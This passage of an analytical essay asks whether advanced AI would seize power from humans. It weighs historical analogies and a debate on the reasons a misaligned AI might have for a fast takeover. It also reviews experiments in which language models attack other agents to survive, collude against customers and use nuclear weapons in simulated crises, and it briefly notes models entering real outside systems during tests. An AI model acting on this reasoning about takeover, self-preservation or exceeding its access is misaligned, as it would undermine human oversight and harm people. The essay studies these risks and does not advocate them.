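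Even the direction of the trend is doubtful. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* uses a catalogue by the researcher Peter Brecke, which is meant to cover the deaths of soldiers and civilians, including those from disease and starvation. The catalogue is incomplete, particularly for the distant past and for places outside Europe. Brecke guessed, with little confidence, that it captures 3 to 5 percent of conflict deaths in 1400 and 90 percent in 1900. Grilo adjusted the data for these gaps, multiplying the recorded deaths for 1400 by at least 20. This moved the deadliest years from the two world wars to the first half of the seventeenth century. Grilo is unsure whether the trend would still be downward under a different adjustment.

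The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the trend was irrelevant because he wasn't worried about new technology making humans fight each other more. He compared advanced AI to a new intelligent species. The only precedent, he said, is humans, whose arrival went very badly for many other species. A less extreme case is the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, which also went very badly for the people already there. Byrnes argued that Native Americans would have learned nothing about what Europeans would do from noticing that better basket weaving never led to more wars between their tribes. He had in mind future systems, not chatbots. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Byrnes, 2024) gives the example of an AI that could take some seed capital and found a company.

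Grilo was happy to think of AIs as a new species, but he saw them as humanity's "mind children". He thought they would be much less hostile than if natural selection had produced them, because people would design them.

Byrnes is right that we can learn little from a worldwide death rate about how powerful newcomers treat the people they find. The record is also weakest outside Europe, where many of the conquests most like his example took place. But humans train AIs and choose which ones to deploy, while nobody in the Americas had any such control over the Europeans who arrived. Matthew Barnett raises a related objection that colonialism was war between societies with separate legal systems and little shared history, whereas AIs would develop within existing human institutions.

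But shared institutions have not always prevented violence. Barnett considers revolutions a reasonable reference class for an AI takeover, and they are one reason he thinks a takeover is possible at all.

### How power is spread today

Barnett's main comparison is with how wealth is distributed among people today, power among countries, and revenue among companies. Each roughly follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few have a great deal and most have little, but a single person, country or company rarely holds more than about 80 percent of the total. He therefore starts from a low probability that any single AI will be able to take over the world.

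The result of this comparison depends on the date chosen. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land. A hundred thousand years ago, the four most powerful groups surely controlled far less than 1 percent. Power is still divided, but among far fewer and larger groups than it was then.

Whether human history predicts how AI agents will behave also depends on what counts as one agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training a system over millions of copies. If a million copies of an AI all worked towards the same goal, they might together hold most of the power even though no single copy held much.

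Barnett doubts that copies would automatically unite. Rival companies will train different AIs, and further training will create differences even among AIs that start out the same. Copies may also have separate interests. A copy that wants to be rich has no reason to make another copy rich, though copies that only want as many paperclips as possible wouldn't care which of them made the paperclips. He also expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, so people would notice power becoming concentrated and could respond. A reader of his outline was less confident that people would respond, since they noticed climate change long ago and have struggled to agree on what to do about it.

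Another reader argued that AIs wouldn't need to unite, noting that Spain conquered much of the Americas while quarrelling with England. This is a serious problem for Barnett's comparison, because power in Europe was divided in just the way he describes. The division that kept European states from conquering one another did not protect people who were much weaker than all of them.

Another reply was that a misaligned AI with a large advantage over humans might expect to lose it, and so would have to use it quickly. Humans now hold most wealth and political power, and with help from powerful AIs they might soon learn to build AIs that reliably share their goals. The misaligned AI would then face the same commitment problem that leads declining states to attack. A peaceful handover would be difficult in the time available, and the AI would lose the advantage of surprise if it negotiated for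 long.

Barnett first answered that this argument assumed misaligned AIs would act as a group. After further discussion, he agreed that a sudden change of power was a real problem, and a stronger reason to expect violence than the others he had set out to rebut. He hoped flexible institutions would give AIs better options than a coup, such as campaigning for their own rights.

The prize might also be far larger than the losses from war. One reader imagined an AI that could build Dyson spheres, vast arrays of solar collectors surrounding stars. Such an AI might consider a 50-year setback from a war on Earth negligible. If it planned a billion years ahead and valued every year equally, it would lose only one part in 20 million of that time to the delay. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything would mean losing a million years on average, 20,000 times as much as the delay. The risk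 of defeat could therefore still deter such an AI, even though the waste of war would not.

### Tolerance between species

The forum essay that discusses Bostrom's sparrows takes a more hopeful view of other species. It argues that powerful creatures with conflicting goals usually settle into one of three relationships. In mutualism, both sides benefit. Ethiopian wolves, for example, roam among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, perhaps because the monkeys make it easier to find rodents. In conflict avoidance, both sides keep away because they lose less that way, as humans and jellyfish mostly do. In indifference, the stronger side ignores the weaker, as people ignore plankton.

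The essay accepts that an AI could have far greater abilities than any animal. But it argues that those abilities would make it easier both to destroy humans and to avoid or cooperate with them, so there is no reason to expect catastrophe more often than in nature.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because one option may get easier more quickly than the other. Suppose a creature needs 100 units of effort to destroy a rival and 20 to work around it. If new abilities cut those amounts to 1 and 10, the creature will switch from working around the rival to destroying it.

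Counting relationships between species also understates the risk of conflict between humans and AIs, because most species have little to do with one another and the count leaves out species that others have wiped out. Humans and AIs would both want energy and land, so the closest comparison is with animals that live where people want to farm or build. The essay agrees that human indifference has badly harmed many rainforest species. It also treats domestication as an acceptable outcome, so even if it is right, humans might end up living somewhat like pet cats.

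### What kept people cooperative

Comparing whole species or societies hides the conditions that made cooperation work. Five seem especially important: similar strength, mutual need, slow change, shared norms and mortality.

Individual humans are fairly equal in strength. Even the strongest person has to sleep, and a few weaker people can usually overpower him. AIs might also be evenly matched with each other, which could keep peace among them, but a superintelligence would not be evenly matched with humans. Human attackers also have to worry that their enemies will copy their weapons, whereas an AI that didn't need to breathe could poison the air without needing a defence against the same poison.

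Mutual need exists at present, but it would weaken as machines took over the work that AIs now rely on people to do.

Human societies usually had years or generations to adjust to a shift in power, though the peoples of the Americas often did not. AIs could change much faster, but it is unclear whether this would make wars more frequent. Barnett recalls seeing data in which wars did not become much more common as economies grew and people made more decisions each year, so he measures the risk in calendar years. A critic replied that economic growth has never made anyone think ten times faster, as AIs might. A society that has a major upheaval once a century could have one every year if it started living a hundred times faster. Barnett doubts that AIs will make important decisions that fast, because they would do better to think carefully than quickly. We can't tell from past wars who is right,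 because no society has ever sped up in that way.

Death has limited human power too. Dictators die, and their successors often change course, so people can sometimes outlast a bad ruler. An AI could last indefinitely, so people might never outlast it, but it would also have a long future to lose if it attacked and failed. Developers often replace current models within a year or two, though, and a model that expected to be replaced would have little to gain from decades of peaceful trade.

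AIs are most likely to share human norms, because they learn from human writing and developers then train them to follow rules. But that writing also includes a great deal about conquest, betrayal and survival at other people's expense. Researchers can already test the effect of this training, unlike the behaviour of a future superintelligence.

### Experiments with language models

In one of the simplest tests, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two copies of a model side by side on a grid, each with 20 units of energy and no way to find more. Standing still used one unit per step and moving used two. An agent that ran out died. Each agent could share its energy with the other, or kill the other and take its energy. The prompt described these rules but didn't include an instruction to survive.

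GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 percent of trials. In many trials, the agents searched for food together until both died.

Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks evidence of a genuine survival instinct, but the behaviour was fragile. When they added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. All these rates are multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials per model. The results also don't fit either side's picture of a rational AI very well. A purely selfish agent would have attacked in this nearly zero-sum situation, but most of the models did not.

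*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) also found large differences between models. In its simulations, agents could share resources fairly, cooperate, or exploit a resource in a way that harmed humans. Some models hardly ever chose the harmful option, while others chose it up to 36 times in one simulation, even when resources were abundant.

The goal researchers give an agent can greatly affect how it behaves. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) ran a small economy of five open models for 30 rounds, five times under each set of conditions. The models used energy to generate text and received it for answering exam questions. A model that ran out stopped working until another model gave it some. When the prompt told each model to maximise its own energy, none gave any away in the main version of the experiment. When it told them to maximise the group's total, 29 percent of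 one small model's actions were donations. That model ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which never happened under the selfish goal.

In another version, a model could pay 10 units to sabotage a job so that nobody earned anything from it. Only one model ever did this, four times in all, and only under the selfish goal. The saboteur lost 10 units and took nothing from its victim, so a selfish agent that cared about its own total had no reason to do it. The experiment therefore didn't test whether these models would refuse a profitable theft.

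Cooperation between AIs can also harm others. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested language models in two games, including Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Economists would normally predict a Nash equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing only its own output. The models tended to cooperate instead when the prompt covered several rounds and the game was not zero-sum. In Cournot competition, firms cooperate by producing less, which makes customers pay more. Hammond and colleagues count this kind of collusion as one of the main dangers of systems with many AIs. AIs that got on well with one another might similarly cooperate in ways that harm humans.

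The most violent results come from a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme.

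Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice when accidents escalated attacks or threats that were already extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

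GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under deadlines, using nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But the pattern fits the worry about temporary advantages, since a model that is losing has little reason to hold back on the final turn.

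Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They asked eight models to advise a government in 151 invented situations, half of them crises that might escalate. They varied the countries and wording and ran every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Threats to use them were more common, at 8 to 22 percent of answers.

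Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, which explains part of the gap between the two studies. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in more than a quarter of games. That is still far below 64 percent. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap either. The settings probably matter more. Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, and every game ended with a winner and a loser. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, with no opponent to beat.

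Their models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. This may partly reflect information about the two countries' policies in the models' training data. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show whether people would have been more careful.

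These experiments are better evidence of how prompts and game rules affect models than of whether models have a settled preference for peace or war. The models had little at stake and no realistic chance of taking over anything. A future AI with stable goals of its own might behave quite differently from a model playing a part that a researcher wrote.

### Break-ins during tests

Some evidence comes from real incidents rather than simulations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of tests in which its models had entered real outside systems.

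Incidents of this kind are weak evidence about deliberate takeover, because a model can enter a system it should have left alone without wanting power. Barnett's argument is about an AI that has its own goals, could win a war, and has to decide whether conquest would serve those goals better than trade, and no one has yet tested a model in that position.
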